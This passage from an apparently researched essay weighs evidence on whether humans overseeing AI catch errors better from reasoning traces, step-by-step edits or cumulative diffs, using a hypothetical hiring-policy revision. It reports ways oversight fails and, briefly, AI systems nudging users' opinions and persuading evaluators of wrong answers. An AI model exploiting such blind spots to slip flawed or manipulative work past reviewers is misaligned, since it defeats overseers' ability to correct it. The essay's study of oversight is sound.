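When people had the extra score, they agreed with the AI 77.3 percent of the time if they saw no reasoning, 81.3 percent with brief reasoning and 81.7 percent with longer reasoning. The score improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with longer reasoning. So people in every group used the score, but they used it less when the AI gave reasons, even though they had decided for themselves first and knew what information the AI lacked.

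These losses may overstate the harm. The researchers measured improvement relative to the first 20 candidates. The AI was the better judge at that stage, when neither side knew about personality fit, so seeing its reasoning had made people slightly more accurate. Part of the smaller improvement may therefore come from a higher starting point. The agreement figures also combine good and bad recommendations.

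The text that participants read was also tidier than real reasoning. The researchers had a model rewrite the AI's original reasoning, so that the longer version gave three reasons for the decision. For the brief version, they told the model to avoid phrases like "difficult to decide". Someone who read the original, doubts included, might have been more willing to overrule the AI. On the other hand, the screen showed personality fit as a number, so nobody had to remember that it mattered. A manager reading the edits to the hiring policy would have to think of carers unprompted, and would be more likely to overlook them after reading a persuasive reason.

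### Judging moral reasoning

Of these studies, *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing value errors. The researchers showed 800 people a picture and a short description of a social situation, with an AI's verdict on whether it was morally acceptable and the reasoning behind that verdict. Each person judged one case. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

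People reported an error in 69.0 percent of the reasoning with a contradiction, 66.3 percent of the reasoning with an invented detail and only 39.4 percent of the reasoning with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5 percent of the sound reasoning. These figures give a d′ of about 0.7 for missing steps, compared with 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for invented details. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in reasoning that six AI models produced without any deliberate tampering. This is a weakness of reading traces to find value errors, because when an AI fails to consider someone, the trace may contain nothing to object to. A diff has an advantage here because it at least marks a paragraph that the AI deleted.

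Reported trust closely followed agreement with the verdict (r = 0.82). The researchers had arranged for half the verdicts to contradict the moral labels in the dataset they used, and this strongly affected how people read the reasoning:

| Verdict | Error reported in sound reasoning | Error reported when a step was missing | Agreement with verdict after sound reasoning (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
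| Matched the dataset's label | 4% | 31% | 5.86 |
| Contradicted it | 27% | 48% | 2.54 |

For missing steps, the criterion fell from about 1.1 when the verdict matched the label to 0.3 when it didn't. People were more likely to find fault with the reasoning, sound or not, when they disliked the conclusion, and they missed more flaws when they liked it. An overseer who already thinks a policy looks fine is therefore probably bad at finding flaws in the steps behind it.

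The last column of the table is more encouraging, because it shows that coherent reasoning did not generally persuade people to accept a verdict that contradicted the label. The reasoning may still have moved them towards it, but Park and colleagues had no group that saw verdicts without reasoning, so there is no way to tell. It is also easy to disagree with a verdict that some behaviour is acceptable. The harm in the hiring policy is much less obvious, and a manager might well agree with the finished text.

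Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who reported an error rated their trust in the AI at 1.99 out of 7 on average. Those who didn't report one rated it at 3.12, almost the same as the 3.23 for sound reasoning. Park and colleagues do not claim that agreement makes people stop looking for errors, because finding an error could also make people trust the AI less.

### From trust to missed errors

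More trust does harm only if people then accept more flawed work, and ratings are an unreliable guide to whether they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked the claims in an AI's answers about research papers to evidence. The 26 participants reported less trust in the AI than they did with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on it did not change detectably. Park and colleagues found that trust could also stay level while error reports fell. When the AI's reasoning used confident phrases such as "without doubt", people reported errors 40.5 percent of the time, compared with 50.4 percent when it hedged. Average trust was 2.70 with confident wording and 2.56 with hedged wording, not a significant difference. (The error rates appear to combine sound and flawed reasoning, so confidence may simply have made people slower to object.)

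A direct test requires counting how many wrong answers people accept with and without the reasoning. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school, so they could follow the subject matter, but the researchers expected few to be able to solve the problems. Each person judged whether eight AI answers were correct and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Half the answers were wrong. The study compared five displays, with 25 people for each. For d′ and c in the table, a hit is the rejection of a wrong answer.

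| What people saw with the problem | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.2% | 60.4% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Answer and full trace | 54.0% | 75.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 51.0% | 66.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Answer and an argument for it | 58.0% | 74.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 46.9% | 67.7% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

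Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative", but their figures support a milder conclusion. Full traces led people to accept many more right answers and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the researchers used to measure false trust, was highest among people who saw no reasoning, at 47.3 percent, compared with 41.9 percent among those who saw full traces.

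The two signal detection numbers help explain this. People who saw the trace seem to have become better at telling right answers from wrong (measured by d′), but they also became readier to accept answers in general (measured by the criterion), which cancelled the expected gain in errors caught. Arguments for and against the answer produced about the same d′ as the full trace but left the criterion unchanged, so people caught more errors. Of the additions, only an argument solely in favour of the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers, and by less than four points.

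All of these results are uncertain because the study had so few participants. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so traces could actually raise or lower how often people accept wrong answers by more than ten points. The improvement in d′ from 0.16 to 0.57 is only about 1.6 standard errors. The study gives good reason to doubt that more trust automatically means more missed errors, but it doesn't rule out a moderate increase.

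It also gives some support to the fluency account. When people found a trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87 percent of the time and judged it correctly 56 percent of the time. When they didn't, they accepted the answer 36 percent of the time and judged it correctly 67 percent of the time. Most of the answers behind the unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace may have been a useful warning. If so, rewriting reasoning to be clear and pleasant to read, as Chen, Gao and Liang did for their experiment, could remove one of the few clues a non-expert has.

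### Solving a problem and auditing an answer

People who favour supervising each step can reply that most of these readers weren't supervising anything. Fernandes and colleagues' participants were trying to solve logic problems, Kim and colleagues' were answering factual questions, and those in the hiring experiment were making predictions. The AI was there to help, and taking its answer was often the easiest option. Of the people who saw full traces in the logic experiment, 35 percent described using the AI as their main source of answers, while only 21 percent described working out their own answer and comparing it with the AI's reasoning. An auditor, by contrast, starts from the possibility that the work is wrong and looks for errors.

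Two results suggest that people who look for flaws in reasoning often find them. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), readers identified the exact faulty step 66.1 percent of the time in an ordinary written trace and 85.2 percent of the time in an interactive graph. Lim and colleagues' participants did even better with a plain list of steps. Neither result shows that seeing the steps works better than seeing the finished work.

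The reply is a fair objection to using the logic, factual and hiring experiments as evidence about oversight, but it works less well against the others. Palod and colleagues' participants only had to judge the AI's answers and earned money for doing it well, yet full traces didn't help them catch more wrong answers. Park and colleagues asked people directly whether the reasoning contained an error, and most of those shown reasoning with a missing step said no. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were also auditing, and they approved more wrong answers after training made the AI's arguments more persuasive.

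An auditor's prior knowledge probably matters as much as the task. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who couldn't check the answers, so they had little but plausibility to go on, and fluency should influence such people most. The people who labelled mathematical steps had the right answer to check against. An overseer looking for value errors is somewhere in between. The manager knows the principle about caring duties, but may not connect it to evening interviews while reading a sensible reason for holding them.

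In all of these experiments, people read all the reasoning they were given and then judged the result. The manager would instead approve or reject each of the six edits to the hiring policy before seeing the next.

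## The case that small changes hide a large drift

Approving edits one at a time can let the work drift. Suppose a reviewer accepts any version that differs from the previous one by no more than a tolerance t. After n changes, the work may differ from the first version by as much as n × t, even though the reviewer applied the rule correctly every time. If the reviewer instead compares each version with the first, no accepted version can differ from it by more than t.

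Drift of this sort can happen even when everyone is careful. People who worry about it usually also claim that a reviewer's sense of what is acceptable shifts as the work changes, and that claim needs evidence from experiments.

### Spread-out and concentrated flaws

Whether it is costly to judge edits separately depends on how the flaw is distributed among them. Imagine that each of the six edits to an unfair policy seems only slightly worse than a sound edit, with a d′ of 0.5. One overseer objects if any single edit seems bad enough. Another adds up their impressions of all six and objects if the total is too high. The six differences add up to 3 units, while the random variation in the impressions partly cancels out and grows only by √6:

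d′ for the total = (6 × 0.5) / √6 ≈ 1.22

Now put the whole 3 units into one edit and make the other five harmless. The total still has a d′ of 1.22, but the bad edit stands out on its own. If both overseers wrongly object to 10 percent of sound policies, they catch these shares of the unfair ones:

| How the overseer judges | Flaw spread over six edits | Flaw in one edit |
|---|---|---|
| Each edit separately | 28% | 83% |
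| All six together | 48% | 48% |

The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the overseer's impressions as independent of each other. Someone who trusts the AI may be too lenient on all six edits, and then adding them up helps less. Still, supporters of step-by-step review and people who worry about drift can both be right, because a flaw that enters at one point is easier to catch there, while harm spread over six edits, as in the hiring policy, is easier to see in the total.

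### The jar experiment

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) seemed to have found psychological drift in the laboratory. In the first of their four studies, 76 people, mostly students, looked at photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 percent. They earned 4 percent of every estimate they approved, but a computer checked one in ten and fined them $5 if the estimate was off by more than 10 percent.

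The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and jumped to $14 in the eleventh. For the other half, they rose by 40 cents a round until they reached the same figure. Leaving out a few cents of random variation, the gradual version went like this:

| Round | Estimate | Rise from the previous round | Amount above the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
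| 1 | $10.00 | | 0% |
| 2 | $10.40 | 4.0% | 4% |
| 3 | $10.80 | 3.8% | 8% |
| 4 | $11.20 | 3.7% | 12% |
| 7 | $12.40 | 3.3% | 24% |
| 11 | $14.00 | 2.9% | 40% |

No single rise was more than 4 percent, but the third took the estimate outside the tolerance. From the eleventh round on, both groups saw the same inflated estimates. Those who had watched the figure rise gradually approved 52 percent of them, compared with 24 percent for those who had seen it jump.

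Bazerman no longer stands by this result. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website that records where the data in Gino's joint papers came from, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. It did not confirm the original finding, and he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". He did not identify the study or give the replication's size or results, so the effect could be absent or just smaller than reported. He also said that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had access to the raw data. The other three studies therefore can't be relied on to support the first, even though participants in one of them earned money for catching inflated estimates.

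The experiment was an imperfect model of reviewing edits because participants had the jar in front of them in every round and could always check the estimate against it. A manager who sees only the latest edit has no such reference. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) is about people whose own indiscretions grow step by step, whereas an overseer has to notice someone else's.

### Slow changes and accumulating doubts

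Gino and Bazerman took part of their idea from research on vision. They cite work by the psychologist Daniel Simons, published in 2000, in which people often failed to notice gradual changes in front of them. The usual explanation is that slow changes don't attract attention the way sudden ones do. An overseer who rereads a policy every week and relies on memory to spot differences could miss gradual changes in a similar way. A diff largely solves that problem, but the manager still has to judge the combined effect of the six changes.

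Psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model in 1992 of how people revise a belief as evidence arrives piece by piece. In their belief-adjustment model, a belief S lies between 0 and 1, and the kth piece of evidence changes it like this:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × [s(xₖ) − R]

Here s(xₖ) is how favourable the new evidence seems, R is the reference point the person judges it against, and wₖ is the weight it receives. When people treat evidence as simply for or against a claim, R is 0. Unfavourable evidence is then weighted in proportion to the current belief, Sₖ₋₁, and favourable evidence in proportion to how far the belief can still rise, 1 − Sₖ₋₁.

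Suppose the manager starts out 0.9 confident that the policy is fair to carers, and each edit seems slightly bad, with s = −0.1. If the weight equals the current belief, confidence falls by a tenth with each edit and reaches about 0.48 after six. Small doubts can therefore accumulate even when someone reviews the edits separately. But if a sensible reason makes each edit look neutral, s is 0 and confidence stays at 0.9 however many edits there are. On this model, step-by-step review fails when the individual edits raise no doubt, which is a real risk with the hiring policy.

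In the model, the order of edits also matters. A manager who starts with a confidence of 0.5 and sees one good edit (s = 0.5) and one equally bad one (s = −0.5) ends at about 0.38 if the bad edit comes last and about 0.63 if the good one does. Someone who weighed both edits together before revising the belief could stay at 0.5. An AI that happened to finish with an attractive edit might therefore leave its overseer with too favorable a view of the whole series.

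### Standards that move

There is sounder evidence that people's standards shift with the cases they have recently seen. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots that ranged from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some students. Those students began to call some dots blue that they had previously excluded. In another study, people played members of a research ethics board and judged 240 proposals. When unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

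Levari and colleagues found that people became stricter as bad cases grew rare, which is the opposite of the effect that would let a drift go unnoticed. This suggests that an overseer who sees mostly harmless edits should become more likely to object to a doubtful one. But when the researchers made blue dots more common, standards relaxed, and participants became less likely to call a given dot blue. An AI whose edits got steadily worse might relax its overseer's standards in a similar way, but the researchers tested the effect of increasing frequency only with dots.

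The shift appeared whether blue dots became rare slowly or abruptly, so it did not depend on gradual change either. It developed over dozens or hundreds of judgments, far more than the six the hiring policy requires. Each case was also separate from the others, whereas successive edits alter the same document.

Feedback can reverse how people's standards shift as targets become rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on rare targets, such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. People who learn after each case whether they were right tend to demand more evidence as targets become rarer, so they miss more of them. In some experiments, miss rates rose from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent. People who sort cases into categories without feedback tend to become more willing to report a rare one. In several more realistic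 tasks, though, withholding feedback only prevented the extra misses and did not make people noticeably more willing to report targets.

The effect of rarity also depends on experience. *Hip fracture or not?* found that when fractures were rare, experts became less willing to diagnose one and novices became more willing. Neither group's sensitivity (d′) changed, which fits the wider finding that rarity mainly affects the criterion. The size of the shift varies too, and it was small in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, which tested whether people broaden their idea of illness as clear symptoms become less common.

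These studies make it plausible that an overseer's criterion will shift during a long review, but they don't show that it will become more lenient. The direction may depend on the feedback the overseer gets, and feedback about value errors is likely to be one-sided. For example, a manager soon learns that a clearer test has made hiring easier, but may never hear from the carers who didn't apply.

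### Drift in AI editing

AI systems do produce drift. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, built DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering 52 kinds of professional work, from accounting to music notation. They gave 19 models real documents and pairs of instructions that should cancel out. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by expense type and then merge them back. A perfect model would restore the original, so a program could measure the damage by comparing the result with the original.

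After 20 such interactions, the three best models, which were among the leaders in early 2026, had corrupted an average of 25 percent of the content. The average for all 19 models was 50 percent. Stronger models have appeared since, so the figures may now be lower.

Laban and colleagues describe the errors behind a 25 percent loss over 20 interactions as "sparse but severe". That makes them more like the flaw concentrated in one edit than an even loss of about 1.4 percent per interaction, and an overseer has the best chance of catching such errors by checking every change. This check would still be hard when the model has reorganised the whole document, because a diff would then mark nearly everything.

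Checking only the early edits would be risky. After two interactions, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91 percent for preserving the document. After 20, GPT-5 scored 48 percent and Kimi 64 percent. An overseer who watched closely only at first would have had little warning of the difference.

No person reviewed the documents in these tests, so the results show that drift happens but not how much of it people would miss. The damage also consisted of capability errors, such as lost or altered content, rather than value errors. The AI could make every edit to the hiring policy exactly as it intended, and the policy would still be unfair.

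### Overseers whose own opinions shift

The overseer's own views may shift along with the document. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others could accept suggestions, word by word, from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. Those who received suggestions shifted towards that side in both their posts and their answers to a later survey. GPT-3 is several generations old, so the study is better evidence that such shifts can happen than of how large they would be today.

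*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how this influence occurs, using logs from 1,291 writing sessions with the same kind of opinionated assistant and interviews with 19 people as they watched replays of their own sessions. Writers often began judging suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, and then built on what the AI had proposed. Topics that appeared in the suggestions were much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the analysis accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers did not notice this influence and felt fully in control because they could always change the final text.

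This comes close to the worry about drift. The writers could reject any suggestion, but the AI still partly set the direction of their essays. A manager who edits a policy with an AI might likewise start to see "a clear test for managers" as the main aim and stop thinking about carers.

But neither study separates the effect of small steps from the effect of reading one-sided arguments. A person who read all the suggestions at once might have changed their mind just as much. The participants also had no principle to uphold, and changing one's mind about social media isn't an error. An overseer who has written down what the policy must protect is better able to notice drift, at least if they reread what they wrote.

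### Comparing with a fixed original

Reviewers can guard against this drift by comparing the latest version with the first one as well as with the previous one. Software that keeps old versions can often show a diff between any two of them. For the hiring policy, a diff between the first and latest versions would show the combined effect of all six edits, so the manager could see both the deleted paragraph and the pattern of disadvantage. This approach keeps much of what is useful in both step-by-step and final-output review.

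However, a good revision would also look quite different from the original, because the company asked for a shorter and more consistent policy. And if the original was unfair, staying close to it would preserve the unfairness. The overseer therefore also needs a fixed statement of the aim and principles, written before the AI starts. This statement is even more important when the AI drafts from scratch, because there is no earlier version to compare against.

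Deciding which differences matter also takes work. Laban and colleagues had to build a separate measure for each kind of document. For recipes, ingredients and steps each made up 40 percent of the score and tips 20 percent. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 would count heavily, but rewriting it as 0.2 kilograms would not count at all. General measures of similarity, including an AI model's judgment, explained at most a quarter of the variation in these scores. A tool for comparing hiring policies would miss the problem unless someone had set it to check the effect on carers.

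Telling overseers to keep their standards fixed may not work. Levari and colleagues told some participants to be consistent and paid others to be, but their idea of blue still shifted. In a Harvard University text republished by Medical Xpress (2018), Gilbert said that being aware of the problem is not enough to prevent it, and that no one yet knew what would.

One possible answer comes from range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci set out in 1965. According to the theory, people judge a case partly by where it falls between the extremes they have seen and partly by how it ranks among the other cases. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* describes two experiments that reproduced the shift with colours, and reports that the theory can predict the shift's size and timing. In a 2022 paper listed by PhilArchive, Levari argued that range-frequency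 effects can both explain the shift and eliminate it. If that also applies to policies, it might help to show the overseer clear examples of fair and unfair rules throughout the review, so that they don't compare each rule only with the latest edits.

None of these experiments tested a cumulative diff with human overseers. A direct test could give two groups the same six edits, showing one group how each version differs from the previous version and the other how it differs from the original. If small changes hide the drift, the second group should catch more of the unfair policies without rejecting more of the fair ones.

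A cumulative diff also takes longer to read as changes accumulate, which is partly why software teams often split large changes into smaller ones for review. After heavy rewriting, the diff may mark almost every line, so the overseer has to read both versions in full. An overseer short of time may go back to checking only the latest edit.

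## The case that it depends on how cheap checking is

An overseer may reasonably skip the full comparison, because checking takes time and effort, and most of that effort finds nothing if most of the AI's work is sound. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people make this trade-off all the time, often without noticing. Showing the steps therefore helps only if it makes an answer easier to verify than to work out from scratch.

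### When a check is worth making

A simple rule captures the idea, although Vasconcelos and colleagues don't express it as a formula. A check is worth making when

p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the work contains a flaw, q is the chance that the check finds the flaw if there is one, L is the loss from letting it through, and c is the cost of the check. In an invented case, p is 0.1 and L is 100, and the overseer can choose between two checks:

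| Check | q | Expected saving (pqL) | Cost (c) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of changes | 0.4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Long reasoning trace | 0.6 | 6 | 8 | −2 |

A sensible overseer reads the short list and skips the long trace, even though the trace would reveal more flaws if read. If the trace is the only check available, the overseer still skips it and catches nothing. An experiment that makes everyone read the trace would miss this problem because it measures q but not c.

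The overseer acts on an estimate of p, so trust can do harm by lowering that estimate. If fluent reasoning lowers it from 0.1 to 0.05, the short check seems to save only 2, less than its cost of 3. The sceptics could therefore be right that visible reasoning raises trust, and the harm would come from people checking less. The decision to check also depends on whose losses the overseer counts. Carers bear most of the harm from the hiring policy, and a manager who gives that harm half its true weight would also skip the short check.

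The rule leaves out false alarms. If the short check also leads the overseer to reject 5 percent of sound work, at a loss of 20 each time, the average loss rises by 0.9 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.9, which removes nearly all of the gain.

### Mazes with and without a path

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their view in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall.

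In the first experiment, the highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest ones, which were 50 squares across, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. They also got more mazes right overall, so they weren't just rejecting more answers. Tracing a line through a big maze is much less work than searching it, but in a small maze the line saves little work.

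In the second experiment, some people saw the route written in words ("left, up, right") beside the maze. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the route highlighted, and about as many as people who saw no route. This is the best evidence for the theory, because the written and highlighted routes contained the same information and differed only in how much effort they took to follow. The result also suggests that an explanation nobody wants to follow may have no effect, rather than raising trust.

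A third, exploratory experiment made the errors harder to miss by turning the AI's route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this display accepted a wrong answer. But colouring the route this way requires already knowing where the error is, and a system that could locate the error wouldn't need an overseer to find it.

The other two experiments looked at the benefits of checking. People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. In the last experiment, participants chose whether to solve a maze for 100 credits with only the AI's answer or for fewer credits with the route as well. The researchers adjusted the smaller payment after each choice to find how much people would give up for the route. In medium mazes, people would give up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for a written one, so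 they seem to have known which was easier to use.

Anyone can see that a route is wrong if it crosses a wall, but there is no equally clear test for errors in the hiring policy. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know whether their results extend to tasks without a correct answer.

### What makes an answer easy to verify

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make a similar argument about AI explanations in general. They compare the maze to problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. They say an explanation is useful if, like a proposed colouring, it lets a person confirm the answer without solving the problem. Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer. For example, a program that classifies film reviews might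 highlight the phrases that led it to label a review positive. Those phrases may be positive, but the reader still has to read the rest of the review to learn that the critic hated the film.

Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In five of them, people with AI explanations did better than either people or the AI alone, and in all five the explanation let people verify the answer. In three more, people with explanations also beat both, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The other 21 showed no such benefit. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, and it is hard to judge whether an explanation allows verification without being influenced by whether it worked. They also limit their claim to single decisions and leave open whether explanations help people audit or debug a system.

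Even an easy check may be able to prove only one of the possible answers. If the task is to say whether a maze has any way out, a legal route proves that it does, but if the route is illegal there may still be another one. Fok and Weld also imagine an AI that says which of three exits is nearest. They expect that showing only the route to that exit would hardly help, because the person would still have to find routes to the other two. Checking the hiring policy has a similar limit. One realistic applicant who loses out because of a sick parent is enough to show a problem, but a sensible reason for each of the six edits doesn't rule out such an applicant.

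Fok and Weld draw on a related distinction that the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos made in 1980. Intellective tasks, such as mathematical puzzles, have an answer that one person can demonstrate to another. Judgmental tasks, such as ethical or aesthetic evaluations, have no such answer, and a group succeeds at them by reaching agreement. Fok and Weld class loan decisions and predictions of reoffending as judgmental. If value errors belong there too, no way of showing the steps could make them as easy to verify as a route through a maze.

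That conclusion may be too strong for a principle that the overseer already accepts. Whether an edit removes an applicant's chance to explain a career break is a matter of fact, and a display could make it easy to check even if it didn't help the overseer judge whether caring duties should count against the applicant.

### Noticing an error and finding it

Lim and colleagues' study of six reasoning formats helps to show which part of checking becomes easier when people see the steps, because its detailed results separate noticing that something is wrong from finding the faulty step. The table gives results for four of the formats.

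| Format | Noticed a planted error | Chose the right step | False alarms | d′ for noticing | Voted most helpful (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 2.8 | 11 |
| Plan, then execution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 2.6 | 13 |
| Series of subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 2.2 | 11 |
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 2.9 | 3 |

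People noticed nearly all the errors in every format, and the direct answer had a slightly higher d′ than the others. The formats differed much more in whether people could locate the error, though a direct answer has hardly any steps to choose from. Knowing which step is faulty helps an overseer who has to correct the work, because they don't have to search for the error. These results give no reason to prefer steps when the overseer only has to accept or reject the work.

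The gap between 21 of 22 and 12 of 21 is hard to attribute to chance, but the difference in false alarms is only two judgments versus five, which could be chance. The claim that people prefer a format that works badly for them is also weakly supported, because the plan format beat the plain steps by only two votes.

The task was unusually clear-cut. Each flawed trace had exactly one planted error, and the student participants could compare the trace with the problem in front of them. Finding such an error is easier than noticing a consideration the AI left out.

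Lim and colleagues also asked people whether they would verify the reasoning before using it for a real decision, on a scale from 1 (definitely) to 5 (no). The average was 1.84 for direct answers, 2.44 for plain steps and 2.64 for the plan format. Someone who has worked through the steps may reasonably feel less need for another check, but someone who has only skimmed them has replaced a real check with a weaker one.

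### Steps that add work

Dividing a task into parts should make it easier to check. He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, where 233 people had to decide whether ten factual claims were true. The AI split each claim into three parts. For a claim about the General Agreement on Trade in Services, the parts were whether the agreement is a treaty, whether its purpose is to extend the trading system to services, and whether every member of the World Trade Organization belongs to it.

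Everyone saw passages from Wikipedia and made a first decision before seeing the AI's advice, which was wrong for three of the ten claims. One group then saw only the advice. A second also saw the AI's three parts and its answer to each. A third judged the three parts for themselves first, and a fourth did that and rated how useful each passage was. The table below averages the results for individual claims. For d′, a hit means rejecting wrong advice.

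| What people did | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the advice only | 66% | 86% | 0.7 |
| Also saw the AI's steps | 76% | 86% | 0.4 |
| Judged each step first | 66% | 80% | 0.4 |
| Judged each step and rated the passages | 68% | 74% | 0.2 |

Just seeing the AI's steps made people accept more wrong advice, apparently by making them doubt themselves. Participants who had the right answer at first and then saw wrong advice kept their answer 73 percent of the time on average when they saw only the advice, but 47 percent when they also saw the steps.

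He and colleagues say that judging each step can help when the AI's advice is misleading. On one of the three claims with misleading advice, the share of people who answered correctly rose from 9 to 26 percent, but on another it fell from 33 to 15 percent, and the average over all three barely changed. With so few claims, that average could easily have come out differently. The loss of accuracy when the AI's advice is right is more consistent, and it happens because people overrule the AI based on their own mistakes.

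The effort of checking may explain these results. The first and third groups had the same passages to read, so dividing the claim organised the reading but didn't reduce it. Rating the passages added a task, and the people who did it reported the most mental effort and got the fewest claims right, at 62 percent compared with 71 percent for those who saw only the advice.

Among people who judged the steps, the half who judged them more accurately got 70 percent of the claims right, and the other half got 58 percent. He et al. take this as a sign that the method works if people engage with it. But careful people would probably do better with any method, and even the more accurate half did no better than the group that saw only the advice.

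### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources are more like the highlighted route. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources raised agreement with right answers, though by less than explanations did, and lowered agreement with wrong ones. A general change in suspicion would have moved both in the same direction, so the sources seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

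One of the questions was whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. The AI's explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 440 million, which makes 48 percent. Anyone can check the division, but readers need a source to confirm the two populations, and a link lets them do that quickly. A link saves less time when people are free to search the web, but Kim and colleagues asked participants not to, so the links were their only way to check.

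Before the experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. On a question about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant first accepted the answer, then looked at the sources, found the mistake and corrected it. Participants checked sources in 30 tasks and still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer in four. They rarely asked for sources until the researchers suggested it, so people may need a reminder to make even an easy check.

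Contradictions are even easier to check, since the reader can spot them from the text alone. ChatGPT told one participant that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and also that each had hosted them twice. In the later experiment, though, only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so the particular questions may partly explain the lower agreement with those answers. Looking for contradictions also doesn't help when the AI's text is consistent, as the six reasons in the hiring example are.

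### Arguments for both answers

An overseer who reads a case for accepting the work may find it hard work to think of the case against it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI could supply that case in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each, about medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People guessed, then questioned an early OpenAI chat model that they knew was right most of the time. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers.

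The model's answer was right for three of every four questions, so people who always adopted it would have scored 75 percent. People who saw both arguments scored 73 percent and those who didn't scored 69 percent, but the arguments had no reliable effect on accuracy overall. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, the arguments did help when the model was wrong. However, people who saw both arguments moved less towards the model's answer in general, with no clear sign that this effect was larger when the answer was wrong. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from greater suspicion of the model, although in the study by Palod and colleagues, opposing arguments seemed to make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

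A second argument saves the overseer from inventing one, but it doubles the reading and doesn't show which side is right. It might be more useful for value errors. Someone arguing briefly against the hiring policy could mention carers, and a manager who knows the company's principle would see the point without further evidence. Someone with no medical training who reads two opposing arguments about surgery has much less basis for choosing between them.

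Participants overcame a wrong answer from the model in 72 of 192 cases, 40 of them by drawing out contradictions, combining what they learned from different questions, or both. They spent around seven minutes on each question. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. Spending time and effort on a check doesn't guarantee a good chance of finding the flaw, and a check that misses it can leave the overseer more certain than before.

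Recchia and colleagues also cast doubt on one of the five successes on Fok and Weld's list, a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people and a chat model did better together than either alone. Their new analysis found that on factual questions, people who had longer conversations were less likely to be right. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. That would be sensible and take little effort, but it involves little checking of the AI's arguments. It works only while people know things that the model doesn't, and that may stay true longer for a company's principles than for medical facts.

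### Making edits cheaper to check

InkSync, the text editor tested in *Beyond the Chat*, applies similar ideas to revisions. It warns writers when an edit adds new information, since those edits are more likely to be wrong, and suggests web searches that make them easier to check. It also records everything the AI wrote, so someone else can audit the finished document without checking text that the AI didn't write. All three features direct effort to where errors are most likely to be found, whereas a reasoning trace gives the overseer more to read. Even so, writers who had the warnings and searches let through more than half of the inaccurate edits.

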